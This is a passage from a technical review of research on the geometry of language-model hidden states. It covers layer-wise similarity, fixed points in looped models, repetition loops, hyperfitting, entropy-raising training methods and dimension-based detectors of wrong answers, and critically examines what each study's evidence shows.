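Mallavarapu and Gu also used a separate text encoder to embed the 30 answers and applied the same analysis to those embeddings. The labels matched in 38 per cent of cases, and the directions mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. Lenient matching alone therefore does not explain the result for hidden states. But they tested only one encoder, and another might have represented style better. In the hidden-state analysis, steering also exaggerated the contrasts that the second model had to label, and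 text embeddings have no equivalent to this. The researchers did not control for length or formatting in that analysis, so some of its directions may partly reflect these too.

The result also varied greatly between models. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35 per cent of the labels matched, slightly fewer than in the text-only comparison. Its first two directions mainly reflected structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style in this model may vary along weaker directions, which they did not examine.

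## Hidden states that stop changing

A model that repeats one sentence over and over seems to be stuck, and researchers have looked for signs that its hidden states also stop changing. Hidden states can be static in several ways. They may hardly change from one layer to the next, be nearly the same whatever the input, or return to the same values as the model generates more tokens. None of these properties implies the others. For example, a model whose late layers hardly change the hidden state can still write varied text, and a looping model can transform each token's vector substantially at every layer.

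### Small steps between layers

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states of neighbouring layers. Their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 in a run of late layers (layers 23 to 28 in one case). The paper calls these layers idle because each seems to add little to its input.

Hidden states can keep changing even when the cosine similarity between consecutive layers is high, so "stop changing" is too strong a description. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees. If the five steps from layer 23 to layer 28 each turn the state by that angle in the same direction, they turn it by 91 degrees in total, leaving the final state almost perpendicular to the first. An update in the same direction as the existing state changes its length but leaves the cosine at 1, however large the update is. Near the output, even a small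 change can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next.

Removing layers is a better test of whether they matter. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which skipping or merging layers had little effect on many tasks, though mathematical reasoning was more sensitive. It also cites a finding by Csordás and colleagues (2025) that extra depth does not necessarily make multi-step reasoning more efficient. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B-Base, they found that the outer layers mostly reinforced directions already in the residual stream, while the middle layers added perpendicular directions or cancelled existing ones. None of this evidence concerns repetitive text.

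### Fixed points in looped models

Looped models apply the same block of layers many times before predicting a token, so their hidden state can reach a fixed point, which is a state that the block returns unchanged. Most transformers don't repeat a single operation, so their states can't settle this way. The looped model Huginn starts from a random state and feeds the input back in at every pass.

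*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) tracks convergence in Huginn with the relative change

$$\rho_{r,t} = \frac{\|h_t^r - h_t^{r-1}\|}{\|h_t^{r-1}\|},$$

where $h_t^r$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after pass $r$. It uses a threshold of 2 per cent. Tokens converge at different times, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. A small step does not guarantee that the state is near its limit, however. If each pass covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance, and that distance equals the length of the state, the change is already below the threshold, but the state needs another 69 passes to get halfway.

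*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) follows up an earlier observation that some tokens' states never settle, and instead circulate in orbits or keep drifting, in which case they are called sliders. On a maths prompt where orbits occurred, they also appeared in the individual layers inside the loop. Across the school maths problems in the GSM8K test set, the same token often had an orbit or a slider in one layer and a fixed point in another.

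A fixed point means only that further passes would not change the prediction for the current token. The input changes with the next token, and the fixed point can change too, so a looped model can converge at every token without repeating itself.

### A Mamba state that barely depends on the sentence

Mamba updates its running summary of the text, the recurrent state, at each token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t.$$

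Here $u_t$ comes from the current token, $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ controls what the token adds. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) ran sentences through Mamba-130M and extracted the state after the last token. The average cosine similarity between the states of two sentences, across 1,000 pairs, was 0.9999. Sentences about cats and sentences about quantum mechanics gave vectors whose first eight coordinates differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

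The researchers then trained a small classifier to judge from this state whether a sentence was grammatical. It labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier could learn nothing because its input was almost constant.

Their other results contradict the second half of this conclusion. The same kind of state gave 79.0 per cent accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, so it must carry some information about the sentence. Readouts taken after every 32 tokens also had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 on a benchmark of sentence pairs, but classifiers using such readouts did better than chance on the grammar task, with a Matthews correlation of 0.246 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 still differ by about 1.4 per cent of their length, and a classifier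 can use these differences if they are consistent.

Wagh and Singh suggest that the state decays slowly and that every token pushes it in roughly the same direction. Suppose, for example, that each token adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one the same for all tokens and one in a random direction, and that the state keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step. After 128 tokens, the shared vectors add up to a length of 72, while the random ones partly cancel and reach only about 7. The states of two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the contributions of two single tokens have a similarity of only 0.5. The state still contains information about the text, but uncentred measures mostly reflect the large constant part. In transformers, the first token's massive activation is a comparable constant part, because it is nearly the same for every input.

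Wagh and Singh have not confirmed this explanation by analysing the weights. They tried removing half of each new contribution's component along the current state, but the similarity stayed at 0.9999 and agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity got worse. All these tests used one small model and existing sentences, so they do not show that the near-constant state makes Mamba's own text repetitive. Mamba also generates text from a learned projection of the state, whereas the tests used the averaged raw state.

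### Changes that do not reach the output

A hidden state can also change without affecting what the model does next. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this as follows:

1. Run two prompts and record the last token's hidden state after the first layer. Call these states $A$ and $B$.
2. Run the first prompt again, replacing $A$ with $A + \alpha(B-A)$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
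3. Measure how far the last token's final hidden state moves from its original value.

In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts ended in "was very" and "was in", which call for different continuations. As $\alpha$ increased, the final state barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues infer that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

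They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of ten-token prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Other model families except Gemma gave similar results.

In the test with book excerpts, the model still had the first prompt's earlier tokens in its context when it received the second prompt's last state. Its output at $\alpha = 1$ may therefore differ from its normal output for the second prompt, and the jump may not mark a boundary between the two prompts' own regions. The curves also show distance as a fraction of the total change, so even a very small total change can produce a proportional curve.

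Stable regions could help sustain a loop by absorbing small differences between one repetition and the next. Janiak and colleagues measured only single predictions, so their results do not test this.

### Why repeated text produces repeated states

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a model must eventually repeat itself if it always picks the most probable token and sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. There are finitely many possible contexts, so one must recur, and from then on the same tokens follow in the same order. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ contexts, so the proof does not explain why real models fall into loops after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

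Real loops usually begin while the original prompt is still in the context, so the hidden states of successive repetitions differ at first. Repetition alone can bring them together, whether the model or a person wrote the repeated text, through the same dilution that makes the final states of long prompts collapse. For example, if attention is uniform, each token in a 100-token prompt has value 1, and each token in a repeated ten-token phrase has value 0, then the average falls by 0.076 from the first repetition to the second, but by only 0.003 from the 50th to the 51st.

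Near-identical hidden states late in a loop are weak evidence that the states caused the loop. Measuring the states before the text starts repeating, or changing them and observing the effect, is more informative.

### Hidden states in reasoning loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in models that write long chains of reasoning. The 700 test problems included long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into a loop on 62 per cent of them. Loops that repeated digits occurred in every kind of model, while loops that repeated whole statements were much more common in reasoning models.

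In the 14-billion-parameter version of this model, the researchers compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive repetitions. Their similarity rose quickly across layers and reached almost 1.0 in later repetitions. So the states approach a cycle in which each token of the repeated passage has its own limit. They would approach a single fixed point only if the model repeated one token.

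To see what happens earlier, Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer states of each sentence and sorted these averages into 200 clusters. In the example they show, the sequence of clusters became periodic well before any sentence repeated word for word. The sentences in this phase were worded differently but meant much the same thing, so the periodic pattern may not have begun before the ideas started repeating.

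The researchers also trained a linear classifier on these states to predict statement loops before they began. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of the loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, but raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of the texts without loops. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the loops, so the classifier may be reacting to what the model has already written.

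Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention. The models attend mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Once repeated passages fill the recent context, they receive more attention, which makes another repetition more likely. In this account, the text and the hidden states reinforce each other. The evidence for this is observational.

### Dimension in a loop

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, asked whether a model's trajectory loses dimension as it begins to repeat itself. They measured the vector of log probabilities for the next token at each step, not the hidden states directly. For a trajectory $x_1, \dots, x_t$, they computed the share of pairs closer together than $\varepsilon$:

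$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|<\varepsilon\big).$$

If this share grows as $\varepsilon^d$ for small $\varepsilon$, the correlation dimension is $d$. In practice, it is the slope of $\log C$ plotted against $\log\varepsilon$.

A trajectory that loops exactly must have a low correlation dimension. If it cycles through ten distinct points many times, about a tenth of all pairs coincide. Once $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest distance between two distinct points, reducing it further doesn't change $C$, so the slope is zero.

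In Du and Tanaka-Ishii's experiments, the dimension fell as generation went on, and fell further at low temperatures, where loops were more common. They also adjusted the temperature continuously to keep prediction entropy constant. Trajectories still collapsed when the chosen entropy was too low, so a loop can form without the entropy first falling towards zero.

An earlier paper by the same researchers shows that low dimension can simply reflect the text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, ran existing texts through models and found an average dimension of 6.27 for encyclopedia articles and 1.83 for explicitly repetitive text. In another test, GPT-4o wrote normal and deliberately flawed answers, and Falcon3-10B processed them:

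| Type of answer | Mean correlation dimension |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 |
| Bland | 4.51 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 |

Falcon's low-dimensional trajectories cannot have caused the repetition, because GPT-4o had already written the answers. Trajectories for incoherent answers also had almost as low a dimension as those for repetitive ones, so a low dimension alone does not show that an answer is repetitive.

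### Interventions on loops

Changing the stored states can prevent some collapses. In the 2026 paper, Du and Tanaka-Ishii weakened the directions that persisted most strongly over time in the value cache, which holds the value vectors of earlier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of runs that did not collapse rose from 8 to 56 per cent. This is causal evidence that information stored from earlier tokens helps sustain the collapse, but it does not show that low dimension itself is the cause, because the change also weakens the influence of the repeated text.

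Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, studied loops mainly in models that take both images and text, using inputs designed to trigger them. For each layer, they compared what attention and the MLP added to the residual stream at matching points of successive repetitions. They then selected a layer where these additions changed little relative to normal text, and damped some coordinates of the residual stream there.

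The selected layers were near the input, and the damping reduced loop rates by 57 per cent on average. The effect varied widely. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the loop rate under an image attack fell from 88 to 8 per cent, but in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the rate under one text attack fell only from 32 to 28 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

The experiment shows that changing early layers can stop a loop. It does not show that static coordinates cause the loop, because the method damps the coordinates in the selected layer that change most between repetitions, rather than the static ones.

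Other work places the mechanism deeper in the network. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hiraoka and Inui in which middle layers detected repeated patterns and higher layers amplified copying. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that such studies mostly used repetition written by hand. This may matter, because *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that repetition following natural text involved different mechanisms from repetition induced by examples in the prompt.

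### Cycles in the text alone

In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), models that repeatedly paraphrased their own output converged to periodic cycles and lost linguistic variety. If each round receives only the text of the previous paraphrase, the hidden states repeat because the input repeats. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) gives a related warning that claims about attractors are fragile when text and random sampling come between one state and the next.

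*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) also uses "fixed point" for a property of text. It starts a deterministic process from random pairs of tokens and counts how often the process reaches a token that leads back to itself. This count can show how easily a model gets stuck on one token, but not whether its hidden states become lower-dimensional as this happens.

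### Reasoning as a trajectory

Jaca and colleagues studied hidden states during ordinary reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, set to always choose the most probable token. The trajectory at a given layer is the sequence of hidden states of the new tokens.

Jaca and colleagues made recurrence plots to find out when the trajectory returns to an earlier region. A recurrence plot is a grid with a dot at position $(i,j)$ if the states at steps $i$ and $j$ are closer than a threshold. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the trajectory take nearly the same path, so an exact loop produces long, evenly spaced diagonals. The dots were mostly isolated at the first layer but formed many short diagonals and blocks at the last layer, where the boundaries between blocks often coincided with a change of subject. They chose each threshold so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3 per cent,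 counted as close, so the plots can be used to compare the pattern of returns but not how often the trajectory returns.

Some plots had regular stripes or grids. These occurred when the model wrote numbered suggestions or reused a template, so they reflect the format of the text.

The researchers also computed the correlation dimension from the hidden states themselves. First-layer states behaved much like random vectors, except that repeated tokens gave identical points. Last-layer states had a much lower-dimensional structure. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this structure but left the first layer largely unaffected, so the last-layer result depends on how tokens are selected.

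Jaca and colleagues do not treat the dimension as a precise value, because it varies with the distance measure. A single short trajectory also covers too narrow a range of distances to measure a high dimension reliably. A thousand tokens give 499,500 pairs, so $C$ can range only from 1/499,500 to 1. If the true dimension is 2, this corresponds to a 707-fold range of $\varepsilon$, which is enough to fit a straight line. In 10 dimensions the range is 3.7-fold, and in 20 it is 1.9-fold. The formula also counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the state moves slowly, these pairs are close because they are close in time, which can lower the estimate.

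The same study found that the text strongly determines the hidden states. When the researchers slightly changed the prompt's embeddings, about 90 per cent of paired runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Once the runs produced different tokens, their hidden states quickly moved apart. With an attention window of intermediate length, the runs never separated, because identical generated tokens filled the window before the change in the prompt could affect the output.

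Zhang, Shen and colleagues also measured the hidden states of generated tokens, but on arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They found that the dimension was lowest in the middle layers.

| | Jaca and colleagues | Zhang, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3 |
| Estimator | Correlation dimension | Maximum likelihood from nearest neighbours |
| Layers compared | First and last | All |
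| Lower dimension | Last layer | Middle layers |

The results are compatible, because a curve can be lowest in the middle and still end below its starting point. But the estimators differ, so one cannot combine their values into a single curve.

The dip in the middle layers also differs from the peak that Cheng and colleagues found at similar depths. They took one token from each of many unrelated texts, whereas Zhang, Shen and colleagues took many tokens from solutions to similar problems. The first token's massive activation cannot explain the dip, because the measurements include only the states from which the model generates its answer.

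Zhang, Shen and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign of abstraction. In a separate test, they gave the model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. A classifier trained on one vocabulary recognised the patterns in the other most accurately in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. These short sequences are very different from the maths solutions used to estimate the dimension, so the evidence linking low dimension to abstraction is that the two effects occur at similar depths.

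## Experiments that change dimension and compare the output

Training a language model until it has almost memorised a small set of texts can make it repeat itself less, and also raises the dimension of the hidden states in its last layer. Researchers have also raised representation entropy with a training penalty or with layers of different widths, then compared accuracy or loss. These experiments come closer to testing causation than correlations do, but each intervention changed both the geometry and other things that affect the output.

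### Training to near-zero loss

Language models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this repetition by training existing models further on a small set of samples until the training loss was close to zero, which they call hyperfitting. Training for so long normally makes a model worse on new text. Yet over long passages, greedy text from the hyperfitted models was more varied than text from top-p sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens, and people preferred the greedy text. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and in image generation.

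In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism, mainly in the 22-layer model TinyLlama-1.1B. They trained it for 260 passes over 2,000 samples, without the usual penalty on large weights. The model became much worse at predicting held-out text. But in 30 greedy continuations of 256 tokens each, the ratio of distinct words to all words rose from 0.400 to 0.684, and the share of repeated word pairs fell from 0.592 to 0.140.

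A text can also gain distinct words by becoming incoherent, so the researchers used MAUVE to compare the output of two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with human writing. The MAUVE score approaches 1 as the two distributions of texts become more alike. Greedy text scored 0.01 to 0.08 before hyperfitting and 0.82 to 0.91 after it. A decoding method called GUARD produced more distinct words than hyperfitting but scored only 0.46 to 0.53. The extra variety from hyperfitting is therefore unlikely to be noise. However, none of these measures captures tone or formality, and Li and colleagues note that their diversity measures do not assess coherence or factual accuracy.

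### Greater certainty and a new ranking

Hyperfitting also makes the model more certain. In TinyLlama, the average prediction entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.86 nats. To test whether greater certainty explains the more varied text, Li and colleagues lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59, which reduced its entropy to 0.88 nats. Its ratio of distinct words barely changed, at 0.397.

If this control also used greedy decoding, as the nearly identical ratio suggests, its result was almost certain in advance. Temperature divides every token's score by the same number, so the order of the scores stays the same. If three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 1, halving the temperature doubles the scores to 6, 4 and 2. The first token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87, but greedy decoding picks it either way. The researchers are still right that greater certainty cannot explain the change,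 so hyperfitting must have changed which token scores highest.

They checked how the original model had ranked the chosen tokens. In a sample of 256 steps, 60.9 per cent had ranked first, 26.2 per cent between second and tenth, and 12.9 per cent lower, some below 200th. When both models were given the same human-written text, only a small fraction of the tokens promoted from below tenth place served to avoid repetition.

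Li and colleagues tested whether the hyperfitted model had learned to favour certain words regardless of context. They selected the 500 tokens whose rank had improved most and added a fraction of their average score increase to the original model's scores. Repetition got worse at every fraction. The ratio of distinct words fell from 0.449 to 0.409 at the smallest fraction, 0.01, and to 0.215 at the largest, 0.5. This rules out a simple preference for those 500 tokens, but not every fixed bias, because the test never lowered the scores of the tokens that hyperfitting demotes.

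### A wider last layer

Li and colleagues then compared the hidden states of the two models layer by layer. In TinyLlama, the early layers changed little, while the participation ratio fell slightly in the middle layers and rose by about 80.8 at the last layer. The other models showed a similar rise, though in Gemma the earlier layers expanded slightly instead of contracting.

| Model | Rise in participation ratio at the last layer | Distinct words, original | Distinct words, hyperfitted |
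|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 80.8 | 0.400 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4 | 0.311 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.4 | 0.315 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.3 | 0.276 | 0.610 |

The last layer's participation ratio also rose when the researchers trained the models on formulaic news articles instead of creative writing. It increased by 64.8 in TinyLlama, 51.1 in Qwen, 37.3 in Llama and 21.0 in Gemma, and the ratio of distinct words at least doubled in every model. Neither effect therefore requires a varied training set.

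A larger rise in participation ratio did not bring a larger gain in variety. Gemma had the smallest rise on both kinds of text but the largest gain in distinct words. The paper's text and tables give only the rises, not the starting values, so proportional rises might match the gains better.

Li and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions give the model room to separate rare tokens that were hard to distinguish before. But the participation ratio can rise sharply without any new directions. Suppose one direction holds 20 per cent of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, which gives a participation ratio of 22. If the dominant direction's share falls to 10 per cent, the ratio rises to 55, although the hidden states still vary along the same 101 directions.

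The expansion could also be a by-product of memorisation. To reach near-zero loss, a model must predict thousands of different tokens with near certainty. The last hidden state then needs a large inner product with a different unembedding vector for each token, which tends to push the states apart. Any context-dependent change in how the model ranks tokens must also appear in the last hidden state, because the model computes its scores from that state alone. An effect at the last layer is therefore expected whether or not dimension plays a part in it.

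Qwen2.5-1.5B fits the proposed explanation poorly. Its participation ratio rose by 28.4, more than Gemma's, but its share of repeated word pairs barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.652, while Gemma's fell from 0.704 to 0.244. A higher participation ratio in the last layer is therefore not enough to stop repetition.

### Training only the last five layers

Since the largest change was at the end of the network, Li and colleagues used LoRA to train only the last five layers and compared the result with LoRA in all layers. The table shows the share of repeated word pairs.

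| Model | Original | Full hyperfitting | LoRA, all layers | LoRA, last five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.592 | 0.140 | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.248 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.657 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.704 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.242 |

With LoRA, training five layers worked about as well as training all of them, so the earlier layers do not have to change. In TinyLlama, however, both LoRA versions achieved only part of the reduction that full hyperfitting did. The researchers attribute the poor result of full hyperfitting in Qwen to harmful changes in its early layers. The results in the table give little support for this, because training all layers with LoRA also changes the early ones and still removes most of the repetition. How LoRA restricts the updates could matter more than which layers are updated.

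This experiment shows that training the last five layers can be enough to reduce repetition, but not that the change in dimension is responsible. The training also alters the directions and lengths of the hidden states, and the researchers report no dimension for the LoRA models. They also did not try training only the first layers or only the middle layers, which might also have reduced repetition.

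The timing could provide a further check. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ratio of distinct words nearly doubled within the first 20 passes and usually peaked between passes 80 and 140. If the last layer expanded only after pass 20, the expansion could not have caused the early gain.

### A penalty on collapse

Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, made the spread of hidden states an explicit aim of training. They suspected that low entropy in the middle layers keeps models from storing the intermediate results they need for arithmetic. Their method adds a penalty to the usual next-token loss. For each position in the text, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states at that position across the texts in a training batch. With $d$ coordinates, and leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the penalty is

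$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big(a\,\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{kk}}\big) + b\sum_{j\neq k} C_{kj}^2\Big),$$

averaged over positions, where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term applies when a coordinate's standard deviation falls below 1. The second applies when two coordinates vary together. If two coordinates both have a variance of 1 but are always equal, the states lie on a line. The first term is then zero, but the second is not, so training pushes the states off that line.

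The researchers mostly applied the penalty to a learned projection of the last layer. The penalty spreads out hidden states from different texts, whereas the reported entropy is that of the tokens within one text. This entropy still rose in the middle layers.

They tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers without writing out the steps. In some runs they inserted two pause tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens contain no information but let the model do more computation before it answers.

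| Training | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens only | 28% | 0% |
| Penalty only | 52% | 0% |
| Penalty and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written-out steps | 100% | 100% |

On four-digit numbers, the penalty alone doubled the accuracy. On five-digit numbers, it raised the entropy in the middle layers but left the accuracy at zero. Pause tokens alone also failed, but combining them with the penalty worked, perhaps because the model needs both distinguishable intermediate results and extra positions in which to compute them. In small models trained from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions, the penalty worked nearly as well without pause tokens.

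These gains have not carried over to more varied problems. Arefin and colleagues report that Seq-VCR raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 19.1 to 20.2 per cent, even with pause tokens, while training on written-out steps gave 43.7 per cent. In a 2025 conference talk on their work on intermediate layers, Skean and colleagues say that Seq-VCR improved mathematical reasoning on GSM8K.

The same talk has the slogan "Low Entropy = High Performance" for transformers that predict the next token, and recommends using the layer with the lowest entropy for text embeddings. This can be consistent with a method that improves performance by raising entropy, because the talk compares existing models and layers, while the penalty changes how a model learns. The tasks also differ, since an embedding can discard details that multiplication needs, such as a carried digit.

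In the experiment most relevant to ordinary text, Arefin and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on web pages, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised average entropy by 3 to 5 per cent, but perplexity, which measures average prediction quality, stayed about the same. They did not compare the style or variety of the texts the two models would write, so the effect of the higher entropy on style remains unknown.

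### Narrow middle layers

Most transformers have the same width at every layer. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) built models that are wide at both ends and narrow in between. The width shrinks until it reaches 30 per cent of the standard width three quarters of the way through the network, then grows again. Each narrow layer reads and updates only part of the residual stream. The remaining coordinates bypass it unchanged, and later, wider layers use them again.

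With the same number of parameters as a standard transformer, these models predicted text slightly better:

| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, variable width |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

In the largest of these models, the difference of 0.025 nats means that perplexity was about 2.5 per cent lower. The average layer was also 11 per cent narrower, which reduces the memory needed to generate text.

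In the standard model with 2 billion parameters, entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. The variable-width model avoided this drop, so making the layers narrower raised the measured entropy. Wu and colleagues suggest that the narrow layers force the model to use its dimensions more evenly.

The way entropy is measured could account for some of the difference, because the calculation uses the whole residual stream, including coordinates that the current layer cannot read. Suppose 100 tokens have identical vectors of length 1 in the part the layer reads and mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the part that bypasses it. The first part alone has an entropy of zero. Together, the two parts have an entropy of 2.97 nats, or 64 per cent of the maximum, although the layer receives the same vector for every token. Measuring the coordinates each layer reads separately would show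 how much of the avoided collapse is real.

The lower loss also may not be caused by the higher entropy. The new design changes the width of each layer, the total size of the residual stream and the route by which early information reaches the late layers. That route clearly affects the loss. In the models with 500 million parameters, filling the returning coordinates with zeros instead of their earlier values raised the loss from 3.099 to 3.124, and computing them with a learned projection raised it to 3.150, worse than the standard model. Wu and colleagues do not report entropy for these alternatives, so the results do not show whether loss and entropy change together. They also do not compare the style of the models' writing.

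### The dimension of a set of answers

Effective rank can also describe a model's output. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. They asked 15 models to write metaphors about 12 topics, with 50 answers per model and topic. A separate embedding model turned each finished answer into one vector, and the researchers measured the cloud of these vectors, which includes no hidden states from the models that wrote the answers.

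When the researchers told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the average effective rank of all answers to a topic rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and the average participation ratio rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The poet prompt produced the shortest answers, so longer answers do not explain the increases.

The number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort the answers by their main idea, then computed an effective number of ideas, the exponential of the entropy of the ideas' shares. This number rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be sorted, but the share of answers that could not be sorted roughly doubled, which makes the comparison less certain. Much of the increase in dimension could therefore reflect new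 wording for the same few ideas.

Answers can have a high dimension but little variety, as the metaphors about time show. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river, and each model's answers were more alike for this topic than for any other. Yet of the 12 topics, time had the highest participation ratio and the second-highest effective rank. Neither measure depends on total variance, so small differences between many river metaphors can give a high dimension if they are spread over many directions. For example, answers with a variance of 0.001 along each of 100 directions score 100 on both measures, while answers with a variance of 0.25 along each of two directions score only 2, although their total variance is five times as large.

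These results show that a prompt can change the dimension of a set of answers. But we can't tell from them whether the prompt widened or narrowed the spread of hidden states in the models that wrote the answers, or whether such a change affected the answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the dimension and then measures style. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features changes style but not the dimension at the steered layer. Preference training and reinforcement learning change the effective rank, but they also directly train the model to give different answers.

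A more direct test would rescale the cloud of hidden states while the model generates text. One could take the earlier cloud, with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and multiply deviations from the mean by 0.76 along the first direction and by 1.41 along the others. The shares would become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the participation ratio would rise from 1.92 to 3.57, while the mean and the total variance would stay the same.

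Even this changes more than the dimension, because it moves individual hidden states and so affects the predictions directly. The experiment would therefore need several controls:

- **Prediction entropy.** Adjusting the temperature would keep the model's average certainty the same. The test would have to include random sampling, because temperature has no effect on greedy decoding.
- **Size of the change.** Rotating the cloud around its mean can move the states equally far on average without changing its dimension. If rotation has the same effect on style, the higher dimension is not needed to explain it.
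- **Choice of directions.** Researchers could reach the same participation ratio by spreading the variance over different sets of directions. If only one set changes the style, those particular directions matter more than their number.

Researchers should measure dimension on the same texts for both versions of the model, because repetitive output lowers the dimension of the states computed from it. They could measure style by asking readers to rate tone and formality without telling them which version wrote each text, and by counting distinct words and repeated phrases in outputs of equal length.

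A good first experiment would use hyperfitted TinyLlama. Researchers could compress its last-layer states to the participation ratio they had before hyperfitting and see whether the repetition returns, then expand the original model's states and see whether its repetition stops. If compression brought the repetition back but an equally large rotation did not, that would be evidence that the higher participation ratio helps prevent repetition.

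## Detectors built on dimension and entropy

A measure can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't affect what it predicts. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, for example, anything that rises with length will help identify them. Three studies have used the intrinsic dimension of hidden states to detect wrong answers, harmful prompts and machine-written text. Their detectors beat several alternatives, but none of the studies checked how much of this success could be explained by simple properties of the text.

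### Wrong answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated a separate dimension for each answer. They had Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets supply a passage to read, while the other two test what the model remembers. The method has three steps:

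1. Take the hidden state of the answer's last token at one layer.
2. Find its $T = 500$ nearest neighbours in a reference set, normally the states of other answers from the same dataset. Call the distances $Q_1 \le \dots \le Q_T$.
3. Compute the local intrinsic dimension
$$m = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

With three neighbours, at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2, the average logarithm is 0.49 and $m$ is its reciprocal, 2.04. Wrong answers tend to have a higher $m$. A refined version repeats the calculation with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolates to a distance of zero, which partly corrects for uneven density.

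Dimension peaks in the middle layers. Detection accuracy rises and falls in the same way, but one or two layers later, so Yin and colleagues use the layer right after the peak in dimension. This rule requires no labelled answers, but they derived it from the same four datasets on which they report their results.

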